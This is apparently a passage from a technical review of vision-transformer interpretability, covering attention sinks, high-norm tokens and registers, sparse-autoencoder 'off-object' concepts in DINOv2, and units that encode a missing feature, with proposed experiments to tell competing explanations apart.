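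$$\hat{x}_k = g_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu}{\sigma} + b_k, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{D}\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2},$$

where $g_k$ and $b_k$ are the learned gain and bias. Set these aside and take the vector used earlier to illustrate kurtosis, with one entry of 100 and 767 entries of +1 or −1. Its standard deviation is about 3.74, so after LayerNorm the large entry is 26.7 and the others have shrunk from 1 to about 0.27. If the large entry were 1,000, it would come out at 27.7, hardly more than before, but the others would shrink to 0.028. So a larger entry mostly makes the mask stronger.

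The mask affects only what each block reads. The small entries keep their size in the token itself, so the mask disappears if a later layer cancels the large entry. This may happen in DINOv2-L. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that the huge values are gone from that model's last-layer output.

Robinson and colleagues proposed masking as a use for the null code and illustrated it with one image at layer 9 of ViT-CLIP. They picked a coordinate that was highly active at several locations with the null code. After LayerNorm, its values at those locations were much smaller, while its values on the image's main features were higher in comparison. Any large entry would have this effect, but a code confined to a few coordinates interferes less with what the other coordinates represent. This could explain why the network uses the same sparse pattern everywhere. They did not test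 the mechanism by intervention, and they think masking is probably only one of the code's uses.

The shrinking follows from the formula, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. It is still unclear whether the network relies on this shrinking. Jiang and colleagues could suppress the effect of misleading text by marking its patches, but average accuracy didn't drop when no patch was marked.

A more direct test would be to calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ without the code's largest coordinates and use these values to normalise only the remaining coordinates. The large coordinates would keep their usual normalised values, so the token would still carry the code, but the patch's features would no longer shrink. If the output stayed the same, the network would not depend on the code to mask those features.

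### A no-op for attention

An attention head's weights sum to one, so it must always attend to something, but it can output almost nothing by attending mostly to a token whose value vector is close to zero. This is the *no-op* account of attention sinks, named after the computer instruction that does nothing.

Suppose a token can attend only to a patch with the value vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and a sink with the value vector (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05.

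| Situation | Weight on patch | Weight on sink | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch relevant, its score 4 above the sink's | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.9 |
| Patch irrelevant, its score 4 below the sink's | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.14 |
| No sink available | 1 | – | 5 |

The sink lets the head reduce its output by a factor of 35. Without it, the patch contributes its full value even when it is irrelevant. In the second row, the sink would dominate an attention map because it receives 98% of the attention, but it supplies only about 0.05 of the output's length, while the patch supplies 0.09.

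The idea is older than the research on vision transformers. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trace it to a 2019 study of the language model BERT, many of whose heads attend almost exclusively to a separator token. They also prove that a strong sink can produce a no-op only if its value vector is short. If every token in a group gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output for each has a length of at most $\delta$, then

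$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value vector and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. For an output of zero and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sink's value can be at most 11% of the longest one. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is $V_{\max}$ itself and excludes nothing, because the other tokens could then cancel a long sink value.

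Fesser and colleagues tested whether training produces such a sink. They trained a single attention head on sequences of 32 random vectors. The head had to leave some tokens unchanged and cancel the others, and it could also attend to a special token that did not count towards the training error. The special token received 99.3% of the attention from tokens that should stay unchanged and 1.2% from the others. Its value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens.

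Setting the sink's value vector to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.500, so attention to the sink transmits whatever vector the sink holds. Blocking attention to the sink raised the error to 0.144, because the tokens then had to attend to tokens with content.

LayerNorm can shorten a token's value vector, because a head computes values from the normalised token. If the head's value weights are zero for the code's large coordinate, only the shrunken entries contribute, and the value vector is about 0.27 times its usual length in the example above. With a large entry of 140 instead of 100, the factor is 0.19. The same large entry could both mask the patch and make its token a harmless target for attention. This fits Robinson and colleagues' finding that ViT-CLIP's query and key weights align with the null code more than its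 value weights do, but nobody appears to have tested the connection in a vision transformer.

The large entry can also help heads distinguish the sink from other tokens. LayerNorm gives all tokens nearly the same length (again without the learned gain and bias), so a high norm doesn't by itself give a token a longer key. But after normalisation the high-norm token points in almost the same direction every time, and training can set the key weights so that this direction produces a high score. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in language models. Tokens with huge entries start out different from each other but point in almost the same direction once those entries appear. Their keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space, which makes them easy to separate from all other keys.

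### A constant bias

A sink with a longer value vector adds something to the other tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* proposes that it adds a constant. The paper splits a head's output for token $i$ into two sums,

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j\in C}\alpha_{ij}v_j + \sum_{j\notin C}\alpha_{ij}v_j,$$

where $C$ contains the tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was nearly identical for all the tokens examined and for different texts. It therefore worked like the bias $b$ in a linear layer $Wx+b$, although the network has no such parameter at that point.

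Massive activations, loosely defined as values above 100 that are also about 1,000 times the median or more, are common but not universal in vision transformers. CLIP's ViT-L and DINOv2-L had fewer than four per image. These activations were always in the same coordinates but at different patches, and their sizes varied little across 1,000 images. The ViT-L trained as a masked autoencoder had none, though one of its coordinates was large at every token. DINOv2-S also had none, which is consistent with its lack of high-norm tokens.

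The mean ablation of CLIP's two largest activations only partly supports the bias account. It showed that those two values can be held constant, but the token's other 1,022 coordinates could still vary with the image, and the class probes on high-norm tokens suggest that they do.

Fixing all registers at their means is a more complete test because it covers every coordinate. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed in the larger DINOv2 models, as in the small one. It went from 84.8 to 85.0% in DINOv2-B and from 86.3 to 86.2% in DINOv2-L, and stayed at 87.0% in DINOv2-giant. The paper concludes that registers act as learned biases, an alternative to Darcet and colleagues' view that they collect information about the whole image. The result is convincing for classification, but the experiment did not test whether the image-specific content of registers matters for segmentation or depth.

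Small language models provided a test of whether networks create massive activations because they lack a bias. The researchers trained a GPT-2 in which every head had one extra key and value, both learned and independent of the text. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Two simpler additions did not get rid of them:

- **An extra key and value fixed at zero.** This is an explicit no-op, but a head can only use it by pushing all its other scores well below zero.
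- **A learned vector added to the head's output for every token.** This is a bias in the strict sense, with the same strength everywhere.

The second failure suggests that a plain constant isn't enough. With the extra key, the added vector is still constant, but each token's attention weight scales it.

Later work on language models by Sun and colleagues supports this revision. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, each with a different change to the architecture. The table's second column shows how common sinks are, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

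| Change | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each entry separately | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |
| Gate on each channel, computed from the current token | 4.5 | 202 | 10.0 |
| Gate on each channel, the same for all inputs | 42.2 | 1,922 | 10.1 |

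The 2024 paper had explained attention sinks as a result of massive activations. The second and third rows show that sinks can form when activations are far smaller than usual. In the third row, one large entry can't shrink the others, so masking through normalisation is impossible, yet sinks were even more common. Sinks nearly disappeared when a gate let each head scale its output according to the input, but a fixed gate made little difference. Sun and colleagues therefore interpret sinks as a substitute for an input-dependent gate.

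Some of this may not apply to images. Sinks also became rare when Sun and colleagues trained only on positions far into a text, and they concluded that sinks mostly help heads concentrate on nearby words. A vision transformer usually processes the same number of patches each time, and every patch can attend to every other, so the pressure toward sinks would have to take a different form.

### Broadcasting to all tokens

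If Darcet and colleagues are right, other tokens retrieve the global information that the marked tokens store. Fesser and colleagues call a sink with a substantial value vector a *broadcast* sink. If nearly all tokens attend to the same sink $s$, the head's output for the whole image is approximately

$$O \approx a_s v_s^{\top},$$

where $a_s$ lists the attention each token gives the sink. Every token receives a multiple of the same vector, so the matrix has a rank of about 1. To measure this, the researchers used the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared.

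A long value vector and a stable rank near 1 don't show that the sink sends information. A constant bias can have both properties too, because they describe a single image. Distinguishing the two requires replacing the sink's value with its value from another image. If the sink carries information about the image, this swap should affect the output in much the same way as inserting an unrelated vector.

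Fesser and colleagues first tried this swap on a task where they knew the right answer. They trained a two-layer network on sequences of random vectors, in which one token was the source and every token had to add a rotated copy of it. Most attention in both layers went to the source. Setting the source's value to zero raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37 when done in the first layer and to 3.07 when done in the second. But replacing it with the source value from another sequence shifted the output towards that sequence's message only in the second layer, where the cosine similarity between the actual and expected shifts was 0.94, compared with 0.16 in the first. Zero ablation alone would have made the first layer look like the more important broadcaster.

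### No-op and broadcast sinks in pretrained vision transformers

In DINOv2-L, DINOv2-giant and an OpenCLIP ViT-L, the token that received the most attention was usually CLS in the early layers and a patch in the deeper ones. Sinks also appeared only in certain heads. In DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

Fesser and colleagues then plotted every sink in DINOv2-giant by the length of its value vector, relative to ordinary tokens, and by the stable rank of the head's output. The sinks formed two groups. One group, mainly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times the ordinary length, as the no-op account predicts. The other group, mainly in the deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length, and the head's output had a stable rank of about 1. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L also had both groups.

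High-norm tokens in DINOv2-giant become evident only from layer 15 of 40, so no-op sinks in earlier layers can't depend on them, and many of those sinks are probably the CLS token. Most broadcast sinks are in the deeper layers, where patches take over as sinks. Counting no-op and broadcast sinks separately for CLS and for patches would show how often a marked background patch serves as a no-op.

To test the two interpretations, Fesser and colleagues changed either the sink's value or the attention it received, and measured the effect on the patch tokens in the last layer:

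| Intervention | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary token's value |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Much less than with an ordinary token's value |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Much larger change | Large change |
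| Remove attention to the sink | Much larger change | Large change |

The no-op column matches the experiment with random vectors. These heads need the sink as a destination, and its value can be zero.

Removing the contribution of the sinks in the broadcast column changes the patch tokens considerably. But another image's sink value, or the average over images, is a fairly good substitute. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the contribution is largely the same for every image in the heads they tested. Broadcasting in those heads therefore mostly means adding a constant bias, which supports the 2024 account more than Darcet and colleagues' idea of shared global information.

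This result is consistent with the class probes, since a token can contain information that the tested heads mostly don't pass on. Other heads might pass it on, and because swapping values had a small effect, the tested heads might also pass on a little image-specific content. The experiment measured changes in patch tokens, not in class predictions. A large change in this measure doesn't necessarily mean that the patch tokens gained or lost detail, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between them intact.

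### What registers and gates change

In DINOv2-giant with registers, most of the attention that had gone to patch and CLS sinks went to the registers instead. The register sinks fell into the same two groups. Most had short value vectors, and a smaller number had values of ordinary length and a stable rank near 1. Registers therefore take over both functions but don't make either unnecessary.

Moving the sinks off the image seems to help the patch tokens more than it helps classification. Fesser and colleagues used LeJEPA, a training method that needs no labels, to train ViT-L models with and without registers, using three random seeds for each. Linear probes scored 69.4% on ImageNet without registers and 69.3% with them. On Pascal VOC segmentation, registers raised the mean overlap from 43.8% to 49.9%, probably because a patch token used as a sink no longer describes its patch.

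They also trained LeJEPA models with a direct replacement for each function. A gate lets each head scale down its output, which should make no-op sinks unnecessary. A *global pathway* combines all tokens into one vector and adds it to each token, while a penalty discourages attention from adding the same vector to every token.

| ViT-L variant | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet (%) | VOC segmentation (%) |
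|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 | 61.0 |

No-op sinks disappear with a gate, as the account predicts, but the evidence is thin. The standard model had one such sink in every four images, out of 368 combinations of layer and head. A head counted if at least 90% of tokens gave half their attention or more to the same token. When Fesser and colleagues required this of every token, the standard model had at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so there were almost none for the gate to remove.

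The increase in broadcast sinks is more reliable, since it appeared under every counting rule tested. In the language models, by contrast, the same kind of gate removed most sinks. More than half of the sinks in the gated ViT were on CLS, so they provide little evidence about background patches. Each variant in the table was trained only once, and the two with the global pathway also started with different layer scaling, so accuracy differences of a point or less are weak evidence that one variant is better.

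### Which functions fit "uninformative region"

All four functions could coexist in one network, and even in one token. A large entry shrinks the token's other features for every block that reads the token. A head whose value weights ignore that entry can then use the token as a no-op, while a head whose weights read it receives a constant. A head that amplifies the remaining entries can use whatever in them varies with the image. So far, direct evidence from pretrained vision transformers shows that no-op sinks and nearly constant broadcasts coexist in DINOv2-giant, with and without registers. Masking follows from the formula wherever a token has a large enough entry, but its importance is untested. Only the artificial task shows a sink that mainly broadcasts information about its input.

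The four functions differ in what the marked token conveys, and "uninformative region" describes only one of them well:

| Function | What the marked token conveys | Is "uninformative region" a fair description? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | That later blocks should give this patch's features little weight | Yes, if the network relies on the mask |
| No-op | Almost nothing, for heads that have nothing to add | Only of where the token usually is |
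| Constant bias | The same vector for every image | Only of where the token usually is |
| Broadcast of image information | Something about the whole image | No |

If the mark acts as a mask, it carries information about its own patch, and moving it to another patch should change what the network computes. If the marked token is a no-op sink, its role is to serve the tokens that attend to it. A token on a dog's ear may attend to a patch of sky because an attention head has nothing useful to add to the ear token, so this attention doesn't show that the sky is uninformative. If the marked token stores a constant bias, a patch of sky is a convenient place for the vector because overwriting the patch's token loses little information.

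The results with registers favour the last two readings, a no-op and a constant bias, because a register can serve as both without corresponding to any image region. "Uninformative region" therefore better describes where plain vision transformers put their high-norm tokens than what those tokens represent. ConvNeXt's null channel may be different, since that network has no attention and therefore no attention sinks. The channel could still serve as a mask, a constant bias or a background detector.

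## Testing concepts that fire everywhere except on the object

An off-object concept is active around an object, but only while the object is in the image. Unlike high-norm tokens and null codes, it does not show up in simple statistics of the activations, so an investigator has to find its direction before testing it.

### From neurons to a dictionary of directions

Checking a token's 768 coordinates one at a time may not be enough, because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A network may also represent far more than 768 features by giving each one a direction that is spread over many coordinates and nearly at right angles to most of the others. The features interfere little as long as only a few are active at once.

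A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without labels. For a token $x$, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i ,$$

where TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and $d_i$ are the learned directions, usually called concepts. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the directions until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. The result is a list of candidates, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accordingly treats them as hypotheses to test.

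Sparse autoencoders work fairly well as a search method for ordinary visual content. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared them on DINOv3 with simpler ways of decomposing activations, including k-means clustering and principal components. The autoencoders' concepts matched the labelled regions of ADE20k, a collection of annotated scenes, better on almost all measures. But these results provide little evidence about off-object concepts, because ADE20k has no label for "everywhere except the object".

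*Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues, describes concepts that fire everywhere except on the object in DINOv2-B with four registers. The model has 261 tokens: 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid, one CLS token and the registers. Their autoencoder learned 32,000 directions from 1.4 million ImageNet images, with about eight active per token, and explained more than 88% of the variance in the tokens. They required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, approximated by 128,000 cluster centres. This makes the dictionary more stable between training runs, but it also affects what an off-object concept can look like.

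### How the concepts rank for a class

Fel and colleagues ranked the concepts by how much each adds to a class score. For a linear classifier with weights $w_j$ for class $j$, the importance of concept $i$ is

$$\text{importance}_{ij} = \overline{z_i}\,(d_i \cdot w_j),$$

the concept's mean activation times its alignment with the classifier's weights. Their classifier reads the average patch token together with CLS. For the average patch token, the product is exactly the concept's contribution to the score.

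The mean runs over all tokens, so a concept gains importance by covering a large area. Suppose one concept has an activation of 1 on 200 of the 256 patches and another has an activation of 4 on 40 patches. Their means are 0.78 and 0.63, so with equal alignment the weak, widespread concept ranks higher. This ranking is correct for a classifier that averages patches, but one that reads only CLS might not use the widespread concept.

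For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important concepts was active on the surroundings but not on the animal. *Into the Rabbit Hull* states in its summary that most ImageNet classes tend to have two dominant concepts, one active on the object and one active everywhere else.

### Where a concept is active and what it depends on

To find out which pixels the concepts depend on, Fel and colleagues used RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and reruns the network. The score of pixel $i$ is the concept's average activation over all the masks $m$ that leave that pixel visible:

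$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m)\,\big|\, m_i = 1\big],$$

where $f$ stands for the network followed by the autoencoder. Each map took 8,000 runs. The animal had the highest scores, and the concept disappeared when masks hid it.

The two maps of the same concept therefore look like opposites, but both are accurate. The activation map shows where the concept is active, and the masking map shows which pixels that activation depends on. Someone who saw only the activation map might conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them. The masking map alone would suggest an ordinary rabbit detector. Attention can explain the difference, because it can carry information from the rabbit's patches to the grass. Hiding one patch of grass then affects little beyond that patch, while hiding the rabbit switches the concept off across the whole image.

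*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives an independent example of a feature that activates most strongly away from the image content that causes it. The feature, labelled "Despair", activated most strongly on a patch of floor in the background, and the researchers traced this activation back through the network to spilled pills. The feature doesn't qualify as an off-object concept, because nothing shows that it avoids the pills or depends on them in every image.

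A concept can also depend on distant pixels while its activation map stays in place. An off-object concept would probably count as local in Ro and colleagues' test with shifted crops, because the gap in its activation map would stay over the animal. Yet the animal determines the concept's activation everywhere else.

Masking can bias the scores because a photograph with covered regions is unlike the images the network learned from. Inpainting the animal would be a cleaner test, with a background region of the same size inpainted as a control. The published evidence consists mainly of example maps, without a count of how many classes have such a concept or a measurement of how far its activation falls when the object is gone. With 32,000 directions to choose from, a few striking maps could be exceptions, although restricting the choice to the top three per class reduces that risk.

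### Null codes and high-norm tokens as alternative explanations

A null code can't explain these maps if the masking results hold, because removing the rabbit should not make it disappear.

A code shared by all images should appear in the dictionary as a concept that is active in every image. Fel and colleagues found three such concepts. All three were weak and encoded position, such as whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. None resembles a null code, though this check could have missed a code confined to a few patches per image.

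It is less clear whether rabbits, foxes and cats have separate off-object directions. The summary by Fel and colleagues describes a pair of concepts for each class, while the 2026 conference version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "a recurring" off-object concept. A single shared direction would mean something like "there is an animal elsewhere" and couldn't help distinguish a rabbit from a fox. Measuring the cosine similarity between the three directions would settle this.

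High-norm patch tokens are also an unlikely cause. The network has registers to take on the high norms, and Darcet and colleagues found such tokens in some DINOv2 models but not in DINOv2-B. Even at DINOv2-giant's rate, only about six of the 256 patches would be high-norm, far too few to cover a whole background. Plotting the token norms alongside the concept's activation map would remove the remaining doubt.

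Registers don't stop information about the object from reaching ordinary background tokens. Lazy aggregation, for example, persisted in a ViT with registers. In DINOv2-B, the registers may not even be the main store of information about the object. Hundreds of concepts were active only on registers, but the ones that Fel and colleagues inspected concerned lighting, motion blur, lens effects and style rather than particular objects.

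### Learned negation or spread-out class information

Fel and colleagues interpret the off-object concepts as a learned negation, "not the object, but the object exists". On this reading, a patch token encodes both that a rabbit is somewhere in the image and that this patch doesn't show it. They are more cautious in one figure caption of the conference version, where they call the masking evidence "suggestive" of negation and mention distributed off-object evidence as another interpretation. In that version's abstract, however, they still say that the concepts implement "object negation".

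The alternative explanation does not involve negation. Suppose attention adds the same vector $e$, representing "rabbit in this image", to every patch token in an image with a rabbit. Let $o$ represent the look of the rabbit's surface and $b$ the look of the background, with all three being orthogonal unit vectors. A token on the rabbit is then $e+o$, a background token in the same image is $e+b$, and a background token in an image without a rabbit is $b$.

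An autoencoder limited to one direction per token can reproduce all three tokens exactly using the directions in this table. Each entry is the dot product of a direction and a token.

| Token | $(e+o)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(e+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the rabbit | **1.41** | 0.71 | 0 |
| Background, rabbit in the image | 0.71 | **1.41** | 1 |
| Background, no rabbit | 0 | 0.71 | **1** |

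The autoencoder's selection step keeps only the largest value in each row. The middle direction is therefore active on the background, inactive on the rabbit, and inactive everywhere when there is no rabbit. This is the full off-object pattern, even though no token contains "not the rabbit". The rabbit's token has a positive dot product with the direction, but the selection step discards it because another value in the row is larger.

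An autoencoder with eight active directions could learn $e$, $o$ and $b$ separately, but a tight limit on active directions favours merging features that often occur together. The rule that every direction must be an average of real tokens also favours merging. In this example, no weighted average of the three tokens equals $e$ alone, because any average that contains $e$ also contains some rabbit surface or background.

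How the classifier works also favours the simpler reading. It averages the patch tokens, so it can't use the fact that a concept is active in one place and silent in another. An off-object concept ranks among the top three because it raises the rabbit score, which makes it positive evidence for a rabbit wherever it occurs. Segmentation, which labels each patch, could make better use of a signal for "not here". Yet the 50 most important concepts for segmentation all followed object boundaries. (This is weak evidence against negation, because the segmentation data was ADE20k, where rabbits and foxes are rare.)

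Fel and colleagues suggest that off-object concepts make recognition more robust by keeping evidence of the class available when something hides the object. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the concepts vanish when the object is masked. The concepts could help only when part of the object is still visible, and nobody has measured whether they do.

On current evidence, spread-out class information is the better explanation, because it accounts for both maps with fewer assumptions and is consistent with the class probes on ordinary patch tokens. But neither explanation has been tested directly.

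### Experiments that would separate the two readings

The entries below are predictions, not results. The first two tests need only the dictionary and ordinary photographs.

| Test | Learned negation | Spread-out class information |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of the off-object direction with tokens on the rabbit | No higher than with tokens on an unrelated object in an image without a rabbit | Higher |
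| Cosine between the rabbit's on-object and off-object directions | No higher than for unrelated pairs | Higher |
| Teapot pasted beside the rabbit | Active on the teapot as on the background | Weaker on the teapot, where another direction may take over |
| Grass replaced with a tiled floor | Unchanged | Unchanged or weaker, depending on how much grass the direction contains |

The first test should use the direction $d_i$ itself, not the autoencoder's activation, because the matrix $W$ may have learned to suppress the concept on rabbits to keep the code sparse. That suppression would be a property of the autoencoder, not of DINOv2. The first two tests should also start by subtracting the average token. All the directions are averages of real tokens, so a component common to all tokens would make every pair look similar.

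Pasting in a second object, such as a teapot, is the most informative edit because a teapot is neither rabbit nor background. If the direction represents "the rabbit is elsewhere", it should be as active on the teapot as on the lawn. A good control is to paste a piece of lawn of the same shape in the same place, so that any effect of pasting itself appears in both images.

Changing the background can provide evidence against the idea that a direction represents the negation of the object, but little evidence for it. If the activation drops when tiles replace the grass, the direction contains some information about grass. If the activation stays the same, the direction may still carry class information that occurs with many kinds of background.

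Ablating the concept by subtracting $z_i d_i$ from every patch token just before the classifier lowers the rabbit score by exactly the concept's importance. This drop follows from the formula and is the same under both readings, so it can't distinguish them. The useful measurement is how many predictions the ablation changes, compared with ablating other concepts of equal importance.

Ablation can distinguish the two interpretations if the model's output is tied to specific locations. An investigator could train a probe to label each patch as rabbit or not rabbit, freeze it, and then remove the direction from the background tokens. If the direction marks patches as "not the rabbit", the probe should mislabel more background patches as rabbit. If the direction carries class information that has spread across the image, the probe should do as well as before or better, because removing the direction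 makes the background tokens less similar to the rabbit tokens.

### Whether another autoencoder would find them

Nobody appears to have replicated off-object concepts in another network, or in DINOv2 with an independently trained dictionary. Replication matters because the features a sparse autoencoder learns can depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only those weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. Features varied more between runs for autoencoders with a TopK step than for those that encourage sparsity with a penalty.

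*Archetypal SAE* (2025) found similar instability in vision models, where small changes to the data could change the dictionary considerably. Older methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The paper introduced the rule that Fel and colleagues later used, which restricts every direction to averages of real activations, and found that it reduced the instability. But a stable method can still return a misleading direction in every run, as it would with the merged direction $(e+b)/\sqrt{2}$ in the example above.

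How stable the features are across runs depends on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. These figures can't be carried over to Fel and colleagues' autoencoder, which had about eight active features per token and used the additional rule.

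*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect the most important concepts to be among the stable ones. It found that stable features carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually. The unstable features still reflect something real, because different runs find the same small subspace but divide it into different directions. If that happens with off-object concepts, a second dictionary might split the rabbit's concept into one for grass and one for indoor floors. Comparing single directions would then miss a match that comparing subspaces would find.

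A replication could follow the procedure in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which pairs the directions of two dictionaries one to one by absolute cosine similarity and, in one measure, counts directions whose best match exceeds 0.7. Off-object concepts need the signed cosine instead, because Fel and colleagues found pairs of nearly opposite directions with opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts, which the absolute value would count as matches. A matching direction's activation should also have the same gap over the animal and vanish when inpainting removes the animal.

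The gap needs checking with a different kind of autoencoder. Standard ones treat each token separately, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that on DINOv2 this breaks concepts into pieces, so that a concept fails to fire on parts of what it is supposed to detect. The paper's alternative, which takes neighbouring patches into account, recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data. Random fragmentation would not produce a rabbit-shaped gap, but it is another reason a concept may not fire at a patch whose token contains the relevant information.

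*Into the Rabbit Hull* gives a more basic reason to doubt its own dictionary. Fel and colleagues propose that tokens are sums of mixtures, for example one of animal types and another of positions, and that concepts are regions instead of directions. They prove that if this is right, the activations of one layer generally don't determine a unique set of components. A different decomposition could then fit the same tokens equally well without any off-object concept. The paper suggests using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow the choice. For the rabbit, that would mean tracing what the background tokens receive from the animal's patches and checking whether the tokens on the animal receive it too.

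## Testing for units that a missing feature activates

A unit may also be active on background because a particular feature, such as a spaniel's snout, is missing there. This is an encoded absence. It differs from a null code, which marks a location without indicating that any particular feature is missing. To confirm an encoded absence, an investigator has to identify the missing feature. The photographs that activate the unit most are little help, because they are the least likely to contain that feature. Hesse and colleagues adapted two standard tools to search for it, then checked the results by pasting patches into photographs.

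### A negative weight and a source of drive

Let $C=1$ if an image $x$ contains a concept and $C=0$ if it doesn't, with everything else in the image unchanged. A unit $z$ encodes the absence of the concept in the context of $x$ if

$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0).$$

A concept can be any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way. People usually want one they can name, but the definition doesn't require it.

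The paper shows that a network can contain such a unit by constructing one. The unit needs a negative weight from a detector of the feature and a source of positive drive that activates it when the feature is missing. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) describes the same two requirements in the logical neuron model of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, where a NOT unit has an inhibitory input and an excitatory input that is always on.

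Suppose a unit helps a network recognise Irish setters, a breed that Hesse and colleagues use as their own illustration. It has a weight of 2 from a detector of red coats, $r$, a weight of −3 from a detector of spaniel snouts, $s$, and a bias $b$:

$$z = b + 2r - 3s, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

| What the location shows | $r$ | $s$ | $z$ and $a$ if $b=0$ | $z$ and $a$ if $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
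| Red coat | 1 | 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Red coat and spaniel snout | 1 | 1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Spaniel snout without red coat | 0 | 1 | −3, 0 | −2, 0 |

The drive determines what the activation map looks like. If it comes only from the coat detector ($b=0$), the unit is active on red coats without spaniel snouts and silent on the lawn, so nobody would take it for a background unit. If the bias supplies a constant drive ($b=1$), the unit is active on the lawn and on anything else that isn't a snout. Only this second kind produces a map that covers the background. (The drive can also come from an average over the previous layer, which would behave more like the bias.)

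The example also shows why the definition mentions a context. With $b=0$, adding a snout to the lawn lowers $z$ from 0 to −3 but leaves $a$ at 0. So if we measure after the ReLU, the unit encodes the snout's absence on a red coat but not on a lawn.

### Searching where the feature is present

Attribution methods divide the value of a unit or class score among the pixels of the input. Hesse and colleagues mainly used Integrated Gradients, which compares the image $x$ with a black baseline image $x'$ and gives pixel $i$ the attribution

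$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

If the two detectors in the example were the inputs and the baseline were zero, this formula would give the coat $2r$ and the snout $-3s$. On a photograph of a setter ($r=1$, $s=0$), these are 2 and 0, because the snout's negative weight is multiplied by zero. On a photograph of a spaniel ($r=0$, $s=1$), the snout gets −3, which shows the negative weight.

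In this second calculation, called *non-target attribution*, the investigator computes attributions for the setter score on photographs of other classes and looks for regions with strongly negative values. Ordinary attribution can also show inhibition if the image contains the inhibiting feature, but images of the target class usually don't.

Feature visualisation has the same gap. It searches for an input that makes a unit as active as possible, which in the example is a red coat with no snout. The resulting image also lacks many irrelevant objects, such as bicycles, so an investigator can't tell from it which absence matters. *Minimisation* searches for the input that makes $z$ as low as possible, which in the example is a snout. The search has to use the value before the ReLU, because afterwards the lawn and the snout both score 0. An investigator can optimise an artificial image or search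 a dataset for the patches with the lowest values.

Neither calculation is new. Targeted adversarial attacks, for example, already use the gradient of a class that the image doesn't show. Hesse and colleagues add the interpretation of the result as a missing feature.

Non-target attribution takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because each class needs maps from images of all the others. The ResNet-50 experiment therefore used minimisation first, to find the ten ImageNet patches that activated each penultimate-layer channel least. Attributions were then computed only on the photographs those patches came from. The average negative attribution was 178.25, compared with 112.44 for random photographs, so the shortcut does find stronger inhibition. But random photographs still reach 63% of the value for the selected photographs, so a negative region in a single map is weak evidence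 that a channel encodes the absence of a feature.

### Two small networks with known answers

Hesse and colleagues built a network by hand so that they could check the methods on a network whose workings they knew. It copies the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of motion vision in flies that subtracts motion in one direction from motion in the opposite direction. A fly can use such a signal to tell sideways motion from an approaching predator, whose growing outline moves in several directions at once.

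The network receives two consecutive video frames. One filter in its first layer detects left-to-right motion and another detects right-to-left motion. The first output is the left-to-right filter's response minus the right-to-left filter's, and the second output is the average of the two responses. If each filter responds with 1 when its motion is present and 0 otherwise, left-to-right motion alone produces outputs of 1 and 0.5, while motion in both directions produces 0 and 1.

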